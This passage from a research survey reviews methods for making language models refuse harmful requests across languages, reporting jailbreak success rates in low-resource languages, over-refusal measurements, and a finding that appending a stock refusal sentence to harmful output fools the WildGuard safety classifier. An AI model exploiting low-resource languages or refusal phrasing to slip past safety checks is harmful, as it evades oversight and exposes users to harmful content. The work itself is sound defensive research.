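In Swahili, LASA raised the share of safe replies on MultiJail from about 50% under the other methods to 87%. In the other six languages, ordinary training on English, Chinese and Korean had already removed most of the problem, and on HarmBench ORPO did slightly better than LASA. These results support the shared-meaning view because refusal spread to Thai, Arabic and Italian under ordinary training, and where it did not spread, the model still held usable information about harm. The size of the Swahili gain is somewhat uncertain, because the judge agreed with human raters on only 80% of the Swahili replies they checked.

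The classifier's effect depended on where it was placed. On Llama-3.1-8B, average attack success was 4.4% with KTO alone. Adding the classifier at the bottleneck lowered it to 2.8%, but adding it at the final layer raised it to 8.0%.

The model also has to understand the language. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier was more accurate in Swahili when the model scored higher on a Swahili version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though the gains levelled off at higher scores. A curve of this shape fits the results almost perfectly, but it has three adjustable parameters, and larger models differ from smaller ones in more than their ability in Swahili.

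LASA is weaker when a prompt only hints at the harm. On requests written in emoji whose meaning was hard to infer, its attack success rate was 11%, compared with 4% for ORPO. Yang and colleagues report that general ability held steady or improved. They report no test of over-refusal, so it is hard to tell how much of the Swahili gain comes from a classifier that flags too many Swahili prompts.

### Pulling translations together

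LASA uses the shared meaning that it finds in the model. The multilingual consistency loss (MLC), which Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, propose, tries to create more of it. A developer needs safety answers in English only, plus translations of the prompts. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows:

1. Run every translation through the model and take the hidden state of the last token at the final layer.
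2. Pass each hidden state through a linear projection, which training adjusts along with the model, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Place these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix and calculate its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how far the columns spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions.
4. Add a penalty that is small when σ₁ is much larger than the rest.

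The penalty for one prompt is

−log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + exp(σ₂/τ) + …) ]

where τ sets how sharply it distinguishes the largest singular value from the others. The total loss is the ordinary English loss, such as that of DPO, plus λ times the average penalty.

With two languages the arithmetic is short. If the cosine similarity between the two vectors is c, and c is not negative, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At a right angle both are 1, and the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. With τ at 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.07 when c is 0.5 and to 0.005 when c is 0.9. (Two vectors pointing in exactly opposite directions would also get a low penalty, since they lie on one line, but translations are unlikely to start out that way.)

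Matching features across languages can erase useful differences when the requests are of different kinds. MLC avoids this because it matches only translations of the same prompt.

Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with prompts in ten languages. They first tested it on 180 held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the collection that also supplied the training data. The table gives the percentage of safe replies.

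| Language | Before training | English-only DPO | DPO with MLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Chinese | 96.1 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Russian | 93.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Japanese | 92.2 | 97.8 | 98.3 |
| Arabic | 93.9 | 96.1 | 98.3 |
| Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Urdu | 33.9 | 50.6 | 92.8 |
| Pashto | 21.1 | 30.0 | 91.1 |
| Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |
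| Average | 59.6 | 66.4 | 95.9 |

English-only DPO raised Bengali and Urdu by about 17 points each but barely changed Swahili. MLC raised every low-resource language above 90%, but it had used prompts in all ten languages, so none of them was unseen.

MultiJail offers a test on unseen languages. The next table gives attack success rates for the same model.

| Language | Prompts used by MLC? | Before training (%) | English-only DPO (%) | DPO with MLC (%) |
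|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 7.30 | 2.86 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | Yes | 4.76 | 1.90 | 0.32 |
| Arabic | Yes | 10.48 | 5.08 | 0.95 |
| Bengali | Yes | 33.02 | 17.78 | 0.95 |
| Swahili | Yes | 30.79 | 25.08 | 0.63 |
| Average | Yes | 17.27 | 10.54 | 0.70 |
| Korean | No | 5.71 | 3.17 | 0.63 |
| Italian | No | 9.52 | 3.49 | 0.63 |
| Javanese | No | 10.16 | 4.13 | 0.32 |
| Thai | No | 8.25 | 5.40 | 0.95 |
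| Vietnamese | No | 6.67 | 1.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | No | 8.06 | 3.62 | 0.51 |

In the five unseen languages, the model gave 127 unsafe replies out of 1,575 before training, 57 after English-only DPO and 8 with MLC. Gemma-2-9B's rate fell from 4.13% to 2.79% with English-only DPO and 0.38% with MLC. But the first model was already safer in the unseen languages before training. Its attack success rate was 8.06% in them, compared with 17.27% in the languages used in training, and it was far lower in each of them than in Bengali or Swahili. The experiment does not show what MLC would do for an unseen language in which the model starts out unsafe.

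The two tests also gave different results for Swahili before training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, 94% of replies failed, but on MultiJail only 31% counted as successful attacks. The scoring probably explains much of this difference. The MultiJail judge can label a reply invalid if it is irrelevant or not a natural sentence, whereas the PKU-SafeRLHF judge grades every reply from 0 to 10.

Bu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They checked general ability with multiple-choice questions, on which Qwen's English score stayed at 76% and its multilingual score fell from 55.2% to 52.7% (Gemma's multilingual score rose). This matters because several of their other results suggest that the model may be refusing too much:

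- Every training pair prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one, so nothing in the English loss discourages needless refusal.
- In low-resource languages the model often replied in English, and it tended to block harmful queries that it understood poorly.
- When they corrupted 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short or inserting unrelated text, the model gave safe replies 96.6% of the time, slightly more often than with clean translations. Its multilingual ability fell to 45.8%.

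Bu and colleagues take the last result to mean that safety training tolerates bad translations. But we would expect the same result if MLC had taught the model to refuse any prompt in an unfamiliar language. Only a test with matched harmless prompts in Swahili or Kurdish could distinguish these explanations.

The replies in English may come from applying the penalty at the final layer, where the model needs information about which language to write in. When Bu and colleagues moved the penalty to middle layers, safety improved less, but the model kept more of its multilingual ability. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that meaning is most clearly shared in the middle of the model.

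Larger size did not by itself improve the transfer of refusal between languages. After English-only DPO, the average share of safe replies in the five low-resource languages rose by 22 points in Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 14 points with 3 billion and 10 points with 7 billion. Bu and colleagues suggest that larger models keep languages in more specialized parts of their hidden states. A larger model may thus understand Swahili better but make less use of its English safety training in that language.

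### Shared safety pathways

A different approach is to identify which parts of the network handle refusal in each language. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) first identified the units that contribute most to refusing harmful prompts, leaving out those that matter as much for harmless ones. They then linked units in neighbouring layers if the units tend to be active together on harmful prompts or if changing one alters the other. They call the linked units a safety pathway, and compared each language's pathway with the English one.

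Models were generally safer in languages that shared more of their pathway with English. Interfering with the shared units made the models much less safe in other languages, while the same interference with random units had little effect. This result is better evidence than the overlap alone because it shows that the models rely on the shared units when they refuse.

Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters in the English pathway, less than 1% of the model. Their analysis gives an approximate condition for English training to help another language u. After a small step of size η on the English loss, the loss in u changes by about

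−η × the sum, over the shared parameters, of (gradient of the loss in u) × (gradient of the English loss)

Sharing parameters is not enough for English training to make the model safer in u. The gradient of a loss determines the direction and size of the adjustment that training makes to the parameters. English training lowers the loss in u if the gradients for the two languages produce similar adjustments to the parameters they share. It has no effect on u if the adjustments are unrelated, and it makes the model less safe in u if they conflict.

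The results with English data alone depended on the model. The table gives attack success rates averaged across languages. AdvBench-x is another set of translated harmful prompts.

| Model | Training data | AdvBench-x (%) | MultiJail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 3.80 | 12.32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | English only | 1.16 | 3.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | English and translations | 0.19 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 22.79 | 15.17 |
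| Qwen3-8B | English only | 5.88 | 23.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | English and translations | 1.82 | 8.29 |

On Gemma, English data produced most of the improvement. On Qwen3, the MultiJail attack success rate was 23.39% after English-only training, up from a listed starting rate of 15.17%. The starting rates for MultiJail and AdvBench-x look swapped, because the paper elsewhere reports a much higher rate on MultiJail than on AdvBench-x. If they were swapped, the MultiJail rate rose from 22.79% to 23.39%. Either way, English-only training did not reduce attack success on MultiJail, while adding translations did.

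When Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data, the average attack success rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. Bengali had the highest remaining rate, at 7.3%, down from 13.0%.

Unlike Bu and colleagues, they measured over-refusal. They used XSTest, a set of harmless English prompts that resemble harmful ones. The refusal rate fell slightly on Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% on Qwen3. Refusals of multilingual exam questions stayed below 1%, but this is an easy test because such questions seldom look harmful.

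### Whether shared meaning replaces the environment view

The environment view has to assume that the model can compute a suitable feature in the new language, and LASA and MLC supply one. LASA reads it from the middle layers, and MLC tries to make the model produce it. Neither result contradicts the theory of invariant prediction.

Shared meaning could also reduce the number of languages that the theory requires. The linear theorem of Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski requires more training languages than dimensions of misleading cues. Script, spelling and vocabulary could account for many of these dimensions in raw text but should matter much less at the semantic bottleneck. An invariance penalty that would fail on the whole model might therefore work on a small classifier at that layer, although no one appears to have tried this on refusal.

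But shared meaning does not ensure that the model learns the right feature. The middle layers probably represent tone similarly across languages too, so in the simple model s(z) would contain the bluntness of a request as well as its intent. If a classifier at the bottleneck learned to detect blunt commands, the shared representation would carry that mistake into every language. Adding faithful translations would not expose the mistake, as with the invariance penalties.

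MLC resembles an invariance method. It treats languages as environments and imposes a stricter condition than IRM, because it requires translations of a prompt to have nearly the same representation, while IRM requires only that the same classifier be optimal in every language. Its gains over English-only DPO are evidence for using several languages in training, but they are little evidence for or against IRM's penalty.

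The evidence only partly supports the claim that the number of training languages is secondary. English-only DPO more than halved attack success in the five unseen MultiJail languages, to 3.62%, the same rate as MPO, which also trains on translated answers. But English-only training left Swahili results almost unchanged in Qwen2.5 and did not help Qwen3 on MultiJail. LASA succeeded in Swahili, but Yang and colleagues always trained on three languages, so this result does not show whether the number of languages matters. Training LASA on English alone, with the same number of examples, would show how much Chinese and Korean contributed.

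## Whether new languages fail through shortcuts, poor understanding or different harms

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in all its training languages but answers many of them in Sinhala. Invariance penalties address one possible cause, which is that the model learned a misleading cue. But the model may also understand Sinhala too poorly to recognize the harm, or it may apply a rule that doesn't suit the people who speak Sinhala. As before, expressing intent z in language l gives the prompt x = g(z, l), y is the correct action and u is the unseen language. The possible causes are then:

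- Shortcuts: the model's action depends on a cue c(x), and P(y|c), the probability of each correct action given the cue, is different in u.
- Poor understanding: the model's hidden state for g(z, u) contains too little information about z.
- Different harms: the correct action depends on local circumstances as well as on z, so the same intent calls for refusal in one place and an answer in another.

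Each cause produces different errors. If the model relies on a shortcut, its errors depend on the cue it learned. For example, a model that learned to refuse blunt commands would answer polite harmful requests in Sinhala and refuse blunt harmless ones, even though it understands both. If the model understands Sinhala poorly, it should also do worse on other tasks in Sinhala, and many of its replies will not address the request. If the harms differ, the model competently applies the rule it learned in other languages, but Sinhala speakers disagree with its decisions on particular topics.

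### Correlation shift and diversity shift

The distinction that Ye and colleagues draw between diversity shift and correlation shift helps to place these causes. Both have exact definitions. Let p be the training distribution, q the new distribution and v a possible value of some feature that does not itself determine the correct action. Then:

diversity shift = ½ × the sum of |p(v) − q(v)| over values that occur in only one of the two distributions

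correlation shift = ½ × the sum of √(p(v)q(v)) × D(v) over values that occur in both

where D(v) is the sum of |p(y|v) − q(y|v)| over the possible actions y. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

Script shows pure diversity shift. If no training language uses the Sinhala script, the diversity shift for script is 1. The wording cue from the earlier example shows pure correlation shift. Both of its values occurred in all three languages, but it was correct 85% of the time over training languages A and B and 10% of the time in language C, so its correlation shift is 0.75.

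A cue that is missing from a new language causes both diversity shift and correlation shift. Suppose half of the training prompts contain a stock phrase, that the phrase predicts the correct action 85% of the time, and that it never appears in Sinhala. The missing phrase adds a diversity shift of 0.25. It also adds a correlation shift of about 0.25, because training requests without the phrase were usually harmless, whereas in Sinhala its absence is uninformative. A model that relies on the phrase will answer all harmful Sinhala requests, however well it understands them.

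Poor understanding comes from diversity shift, because the new language's words and grammar are unfamiliar to the model. But diversity shift doesn't always cause failure, since a model may connect the new words to meanings it has already learned. *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same.

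Different harms fall outside both definitions, because Ye and colleagues assume that the features which determine the answer occur in both environments and predict the same answer in each. An invariance penalty relies on the same assumption. The assumption fails when harms differ between languages, because the same features can then predict different answers. It also fails in effect when the model understands a language too poorly to compute the features, even if they are present in the text.

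A developer would learn little by estimating these shifts from raw text. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two environments apart and then examine its features. A network could tell two languages apart by script or vocabulary alone, so almost any new language would show a large diversity shift. Hidden states from the language model's middle layers, where translations lie close together, would probably be more informative.

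### Is harm unrecognized or recognized and ignored?

Models may fail in low-resource languages because they do not distinguish harmful from harmless requests clearly enough. *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) compared the hidden states of seven models before and after safety training and found large disparities between high-resource and low-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) measured how far the hidden states of harmful prompts lie from the region that harmless prompts occupy. This distance was significantly smaller in low-resource languages than in English, and the shortfall correlated strongly with attack success. Training that used the shortfall as a signal brought attack success in low-resource languages close to zero.

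Aziz and colleagues dispute this explanation. They calculated a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages, using the same subtraction of averages that gives a refusal direction. They then scored prompts in 23 languages by how far each lies along this direction. They tested the scores with the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. However, harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

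The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. In French, harmless prompts score from 1 to 4 and harmful ones from 6 to 9. In Sinhala, harmless prompts score from 0 to 2 and harmful ones from 3 to 4.5. The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model answers every harmful Sinhala request. The gap between harmless and harmful prompts is 2 in French and 1 in Sinhala, so a study of margins would also find a smaller margin in the language where attacks succeed.

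A correlation between margin and attack success therefore can't show whether the model fails to recognize harm or recognizes it without refusing. Aziz and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained a small classifier on hidden states from the high-resource languages, together with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. While the model wrote its answer, they added the harmfulness direction if the classifier judged the prompt harmful and removed it otherwise. Across three models and six low-resource languages, refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. They did not change the models' weights, so much of the information about harm must already have been in the models.

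The average hides large differences, as some of their results show.

| Model and language | Harmful refused, before (%) | Harmless refused, before (%) | Harmful refused, after (%) | Harmless refused, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Burmese | 54.9 | 3.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Sinhala | 40.9 | 4.8 | 64.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 32.2 | 10.4 |
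| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 87.2 | 48.6 |

In Burmese, Gemma could already recognize most of the harmful prompts and mainly needed a lower threshold for refusing them. Qwen seems to understand Amharic much less well, because it originally refused harmful and harmless prompts at similarly low rates and still answered two thirds of the harmful ones after the intervention. In Yoruba, Qwen hardly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, of which it refused 39.8%. Counting only harmful prompts would hide this and make Qwen look almost twice as safe in Yoruba as in Swahili.

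The remaining failures also had different causes in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the unrefused prompts, but adding the harmfulness direction did not make the model refuse them.

The AUC results may overstate how well models recognize harm. Aziz and colleagues did not use matched pairs, in which only the harmful phrase changes, so their direction could partly separate the prompts by topic or style. Ifebi and colleagues used such pairs and trained a separate classifier for each language. The AUC was at least 0.85 in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, even where the models often complied, but approached chance in the late layers in Yoruba and Zulu. Aziz and colleagues measured the middle layers, which may explain part of the difference. Models may therefore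 recognize harm without refusing in Hindi but largely fail to recognize it in Yoruba.

A downward shift in scores can reflect either a shortcut or poor understanding. If harmful and harmless scores fall by the same amount, the decision depends on the language, and safety training in languages with different shifts could teach the model to ignore the language. If harmful scores fall further, the model is detecting less of the harm.

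### Reading the replies in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Native speakers can often tell from a reply whether the model understood the request. Oppong and colleagues built the LoDNA dataset from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should decline. They machine-translated the requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote localized versions. Native speakers also read the models' replies.

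Many replies showed little understanding. Qwen2.5 produced badly corrupted Amharic script and switched to French, Wolof or Yoruba when answering in Twi. AfriqueQwen, a model intended for African languages, copied Twi prompts back and inserted Bible verses. But Mistral complied with one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it clearly understood the request.

Yet in Mistral, harmful Swahili prompts retained −7% of the English refusal signal, so a low retained share is not a reliable sign of poor understanding. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* likewise reports that models have a refusal mechanism but that it fails to activate for Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa.

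Oppong and colleagues also estimated the probability that a model would give a standard refusal, which averaged about 1% for both the literal and the localized prompts. This figure is hard to interpret because a model may refuse in other words or another language, and poor fluency lowers the probability of any standard phrase.

### Low attack rates that reflect incomprehension

A model can look safe in a language it understands poorly, because it rarely gives unsafe replies, but it also rarely refuses. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* calls this "safety-by-failure". The study found it in PALO and PARROT, two models that read both text and images and gained their multilingual ability late in training, through instruction tuning. They followed harmful text inside images when it was in English, but could rarely read it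 in other scripts.

Qwen3-VL, whose developers used multilingual data throughout training, behaved differently. It refused often in every language, and its unsafe rate was lowest in English and highest in the languages where PALO and PARROT had looked safest. We would expect this if better understanding lets a model both refuse more requests and fulfil more of them, though the models differ in other ways too.

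*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that Aya-101, an open multilingual model, had an attack success rate of 60% in English and 25% in Yoruba. The model refused 5% of the English prompts and none of the Yoruba ones, so refusal cannot explain the lower rate in Yoruba.

*TukaBench* (2026) therefore counts unsafe replies, refusals and "deflections" separately. A deflection is a reply that is off-target or shows that the model did not understand. Amharic and Hausa have similar amounts of digital text, but models consistently deflected far more often in Amharic than in Hausa, without a matching difference in attack success. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) similarly found that language affected the mix of harmful, harmless and irrelevant replies but had no statistically significant effect on the share that were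 harmful.

Replies that researchers cannot score create a related problem. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus-70B gets stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts. Attacks using translated prompts succeeded 9.0% of the time in Amharic and 19.5% in Albanian, but the Amharic figure covers only the minority of prompts that produced a usable reply, and those prompts are not a random sample.

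Models can also refuse because they are weak in a language. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that, before safety tuning, a base model looked very safe in Hausa when only refusals were counted, but almost all of those refusals were of poor quality because the model could barely write Hausa. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 was safe in 45.0% of Hausa tests and 36.7% of English ones, and attributes the difference to refusals made out of uncertainty. Neither a low attack success rate nor a high refusal rate is enough to show that a model recognized the harm.

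### The evidence for shortcuts

There is little direct evidence that safety-tuned models rely on cues tied to their training languages. In the closest test, Ifebi and colleagues changed the script of requests or translated them back and forth, which was meant to preserve their meaning. Both changes often affected whether a model refused. This could be because the models use script or phrasing as a shortcut, or because they understand the changed text poorly. The analysis suggests that changing the script can destroy the model's internal representation of harm, and that repeated translation can alter the meaning of a request.

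Research on safety classifiers shows more clearly how a fixed phrase can become a shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that judge whether a model's response is harmful. In WildGuardMix, a common training set, half of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts are refusals, and all of these refusals are labelled "unharmful". A classifier can therefore learn to treat the language of refusal as proof that a response is safe.

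To test this, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to harmful responses without removing the harmful content. For 37.7% of the responses, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the verdict of WildGuard, a classifier trained on this dataset, from harmful to unharmful. Three control sentences did so for only 0.7%. For two classifiers trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses, refusal sentences changed the verdict about 5% of the time, only slightly more often than control sentences.

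This supports the basic idea of the invariance view, since the classifiers learned an incidental feature of the training data and more varied data seems to have prevented it. But the study did not compare languages, and it tested models that judge responses rather than models that refuse requests. It also raises a measurement problem for Ifebi and colleagues, who used WildGuard to identify refusals. Adding a refusal sentence to harmful responses made WildGuard relabel many of them as refusals, so it may count a reply as safe when a model apologizes and then complies.

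The names of groups may also act as cues. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models hateful requests about 16 minority groups in English and Portuguese. The share of requests that a model resisted varied by up to 42% depending on the group targeted. They conclude that models learn separate safeguards for particular groups instead of a general idea of harm. If so, models could fail to protect groups that matter in a new language but rarely appear in safety data. But the requests about each group came from different source texts, so some of the variation may reflect how explicit those texts were. Brito and colleagues also found that training a small model with DPO greatly improved protection for groups left out of the training, which suggests that models can learn a more general safeguard.

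### When the correct action differs

All of this assumes that the same rule is correct everywhere. The strongest objection is that some harms exist only in some places. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) drew an early distinction between global harms, which people would recognize anywhere, and local harms, which depend on a particular culture or history.

In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) present a test set for Indonesia that includes requests that advocate a region's separation from the country, misuse the national ideology of Pancasila to justify harm, or insult local beliefs. They expect models to refuse to advocate separatism, although advocating a region's independence may be ordinary political speech elsewhere. On disputed historical events, they expect models to explain that there are several interpretations instead of favouring one.

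Translation can also remove a harm. Brito and colleagues point out that a reference to watermelon that is racist in American English is not offensive in Portuguese. A translated safety dataset would still label it "harmful", so a model trained on that dataset would learn to refuse something harmless. The opposite error, failing to refuse something harmful, is harder to detect because slurs that exist only in the new language never appear in a translated dataset.

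An invariance penalty could make a model worse at handling local harms, because it discourages the model from basing refusals on any topic that calls for refusal in only some languages. If a developer wants the model to refuse requests for separatist advocacy in Indonesian but answer them in another training language, a model that ignores the topic will get one of the two languages wrong. A model trained on pooled data could learn to refuse the topic only in Indonesian.

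*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* provides some evidence that models miss local harms in a language they understand. Nigerian Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English, and in both languages the models refused 52% of direct harmful instructions and had an attack success rate of 27%. For prompts about cultural stereotypes and discrimination, the attack success rate in Pidgin was 44%. The models also had low refusal rates for these prompts in English, so the language of the prompt is unlikely to be the main problem.

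The native speakers who localized LoDNA's prompts changed the wording and cultural references but kept the harmful intent, as did the people who localized prompts for Neuwinger and colleagues. Such prompts test whether a model recognizes a familiar harm in a local setting, but they can't show whether people there consider different things harmful.

### Local facts as inputs to one rule

Defenders of invariance can reply that the rule stays the same if local facts are among its inputs. Instead of y = r(z), the correct action becomes

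y = r(z, k)

where k stands for the relevant local facts, such as the law, the history of a conflict or the meaning of a slur. "Do not help someone insult an ethnic group" can then hold everywhere, although the insulting words differ. In the separatism example, the topic alone does not have a stable relation to the correct action, but the topic and the country together do.

This is also more accurate than a separate rule for each language, because a person's language does not reliably indicate where they are. People speak Swahili in several countries with different laws, and someone in Jakarta may write in English.

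The IndoSafety experiments provide some support. Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2-8B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on 2,014 prompts in formal Indonesian paired with safe answers. They then tested it on 500 prompts in each of several language varieties. The table gives the share of unsafe replies, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Variety | Indonesia-specific harms, before (%) | Indonesia-specific harms, after (%) | General harms, before (%) | General harms, after (%) |
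|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 46 | 9 | 38 | 6 |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 43 | 4 | 29 | 6 |
| Javanese | 49 | 12 | 36 | 8 |
| Sundanese | 44 | 12 | 33 | 8 |

This training included no Javanese or Sundanese, but unsafe replies about Indonesia-specific harms fell by about three quarters in both languages. Unsafe replies about general harms fell by about the same proportion. This makes sense if the model learned facts and norms that apply across Indonesia and used them in other languages spoken there.

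The result has several weaknesses. The training and test prompts came from the same collection, and GPT-4o both wrote the safe answers and judged the results. The experiment included no harmless prompts, so it couldn't show whether the model had simply learned to refuse or avoid Indonesian topics. It also didn't test the harder case, in which people use one language in places with different rules.

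The reply is also empty if k is just the name of the language, because r(z, k) can then be a completely different rule for each language, and calling it "invariant" adds nothing. The claim has content only if the same local facts apply in more than one language, as in Indonesia, or if the model can apply a familiar rule to new facts. The model also needs the value of k, but a prompt rarely states which country's law applies, so the developer may have to supply it as a written policy. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes as the first policy-based safety benchmark for African languages, takes this approach. Someone still has to decide which local rules deserve to be followed, for example when a government bans criticism of itself.

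### Measurements that would tell the causes apart

No published study appears to have separated all of these causes in one language. A developer could do so with the following measurements.

| Measurement in the failing language | If a shortcut failed | If the model understands poorly | If the harms differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local raters' agreement with the benchmark's labels | High | High | Low on particular topics |
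| Accuracy when translating or summarizing the requests | High | Low | High |
| Share of irrelevant replies | Low | High | Low |
| Separation of matched harmful and harmless prompts in the hidden states | Good | Poor | Good for general harms, poor for local ones |
| Effect of changing tone or stock phrases while keeping the intent | Large | Small | Small |
| Result when the same request is in English, with local details kept | Depends on whether English restores the cue | Failure mostly disappears | Failure remains |

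Raters should check the labels first, because the other results mean little if the labels are wrong. They should judge harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, since a model that refuses both equally often is not distinguishing between them. The tests of understanding come next. If the model summarizes a harmful request accurately and its hidden states separate matched pairs, but it still complies, the likely cause is either a shortcut or a shift in scores.

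Changing the cue can distinguish a shortcut from shifted scores. The developer could write each harmful request and its harmless counterpart in both a blunt and a polite version. If bluntness is the shortcut, the model will refuse the blunt versions more often, whether or not the request is harmful. If the scores have shifted, refusal will be low in both versions, and a threshold set with a few local examples should restore much of it. Script is a poor cue for this test because changing it can also affect understanding. About 95 prompts in each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusal from 60% to 40%.

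The developer should repeat these measurements for each type of harm. A model may understand Sinhala requests about weapons but misread slang about drugs and not know a local slur. A single attack success rate for Sinhala would combine all three cases.

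## What happens to languages left out of safety training

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in Sinhala can collect Sinhala safety data, or train on other languages and rely on refusal transferring to Sinhala. Researchers disagree about how well refusal transfers, and about whether adding languages helps more than adding the same number of examples in one language. Most experiments add languages and data together, so they provide much more evidence about transfer than about whether extra languages help more than extra data alone.

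An early experiment suggested that safety training in English alone could be enough. *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) used DPO on English pairs to train models to prefer non-toxic continuations of a text. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The training carried over better when the model was better at matching English sentences with their translations. These results may not extend to refusal, because a model can become less toxic by avoiding certain wording but has to recognize what the user wants to refuse a request.

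### Harmful and harmless requests from one template

Neuwinger and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested refusal in 16 languages that they had left out of safety training. They first needed harmful prompts in dozens of languages, which are hard to produce automatically because safety-trained models often refuse even to translate them. Their solution, MSafeTemp, removes the harmful words before translation:

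1. A generator model finds the words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled slots. For example, "Explain how to make heroin at home" becomes "Explain how to make ILLICIT SUBSTANCE at home".
2. The generator translates this template and writes two paraphrases in each language. A separate judge model checks the results.
3. The generator fills the slots in the target language. Harmful fillings recreate the original kind of request, and harmless ones, such as "bread", create a benign counterpart. For some prompts it uses local groups, events or institutions from a "cultural card" for that language.
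4. The judge checks the finished prompts and discards those that have lost their meaning or have the wrong label.

The researchers expanded 2,000 harmful English prompts from WildGuardMix into 44 languages for training. For testing, they expanded 200 prompts from HarmBench into the same 44 languages and the 16 held-out ones, so the test requests were new even in the languages used for training.

The SFT data contained about 208,000 harmful prompts with refusals and 201,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. General instructions supplied nearly three quarters of the training signal. The fine-tuned Apertus-8B seldom complied with harmful prompts, so 91% of the answer pairs in its DPO data concerned harmless ones, and DPO mainly trained the model not to over-refuse.

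This is ordinary pooled training, but the templates remove many misleading cues from the data. A harmful request and its benign counterpart share the same tone and sentence structure, so the model cannot use bluntness to tell them apart. The developer doesn't have to identify the cue in advance, as they would when rewriting blunt prompts politely.

Neuwinger and colleagues still had to remove one cue by hand. In the safety data, short requests beginning with words such as "Write" or "Explain" were almost always paired with refusals. A model could have learned to refuse short commands, so the team added about 25,000 short harmless ones.

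### Results in 43 trained and 16 held-out languages

The table compares three instruction-tuned models before training and after both SFT and DPO. It leaves out English. The over-refusal averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each language.

| Model | Languages | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Over-refusal before (%) | Over-refusal after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Trained | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
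| Apertus-8B | Held out | 11.0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Trained | 24.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 22.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Held out | 15.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Trained | 16.0 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Held out | 16.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.8 |

Refusal carried over well to languages left out of safety training. In Llama, attack success fell by almost the same amount in these languages as in those with safety data, and the largest remaining gap between the two groups, in Apertus, was 1.2 points. Results were similar for prompts with local details, whose attack success rate in 15 held-out languages fell from 13.7% to 0.1% in Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% in Llama.

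The training that produced these gains affected over-refusal differently in each model. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests than before in both groups of languages. Olmo refused far more, including 45% of those in Swahili, which makes its attack success rate of 1.0% there less impressive. In Llama, over-refusal barely changed in the trained languages but rose in the held-out ones, reaching 16% in Icelandic and 15% in Irish. All three models also became worse at GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems in English, with Llama's score falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

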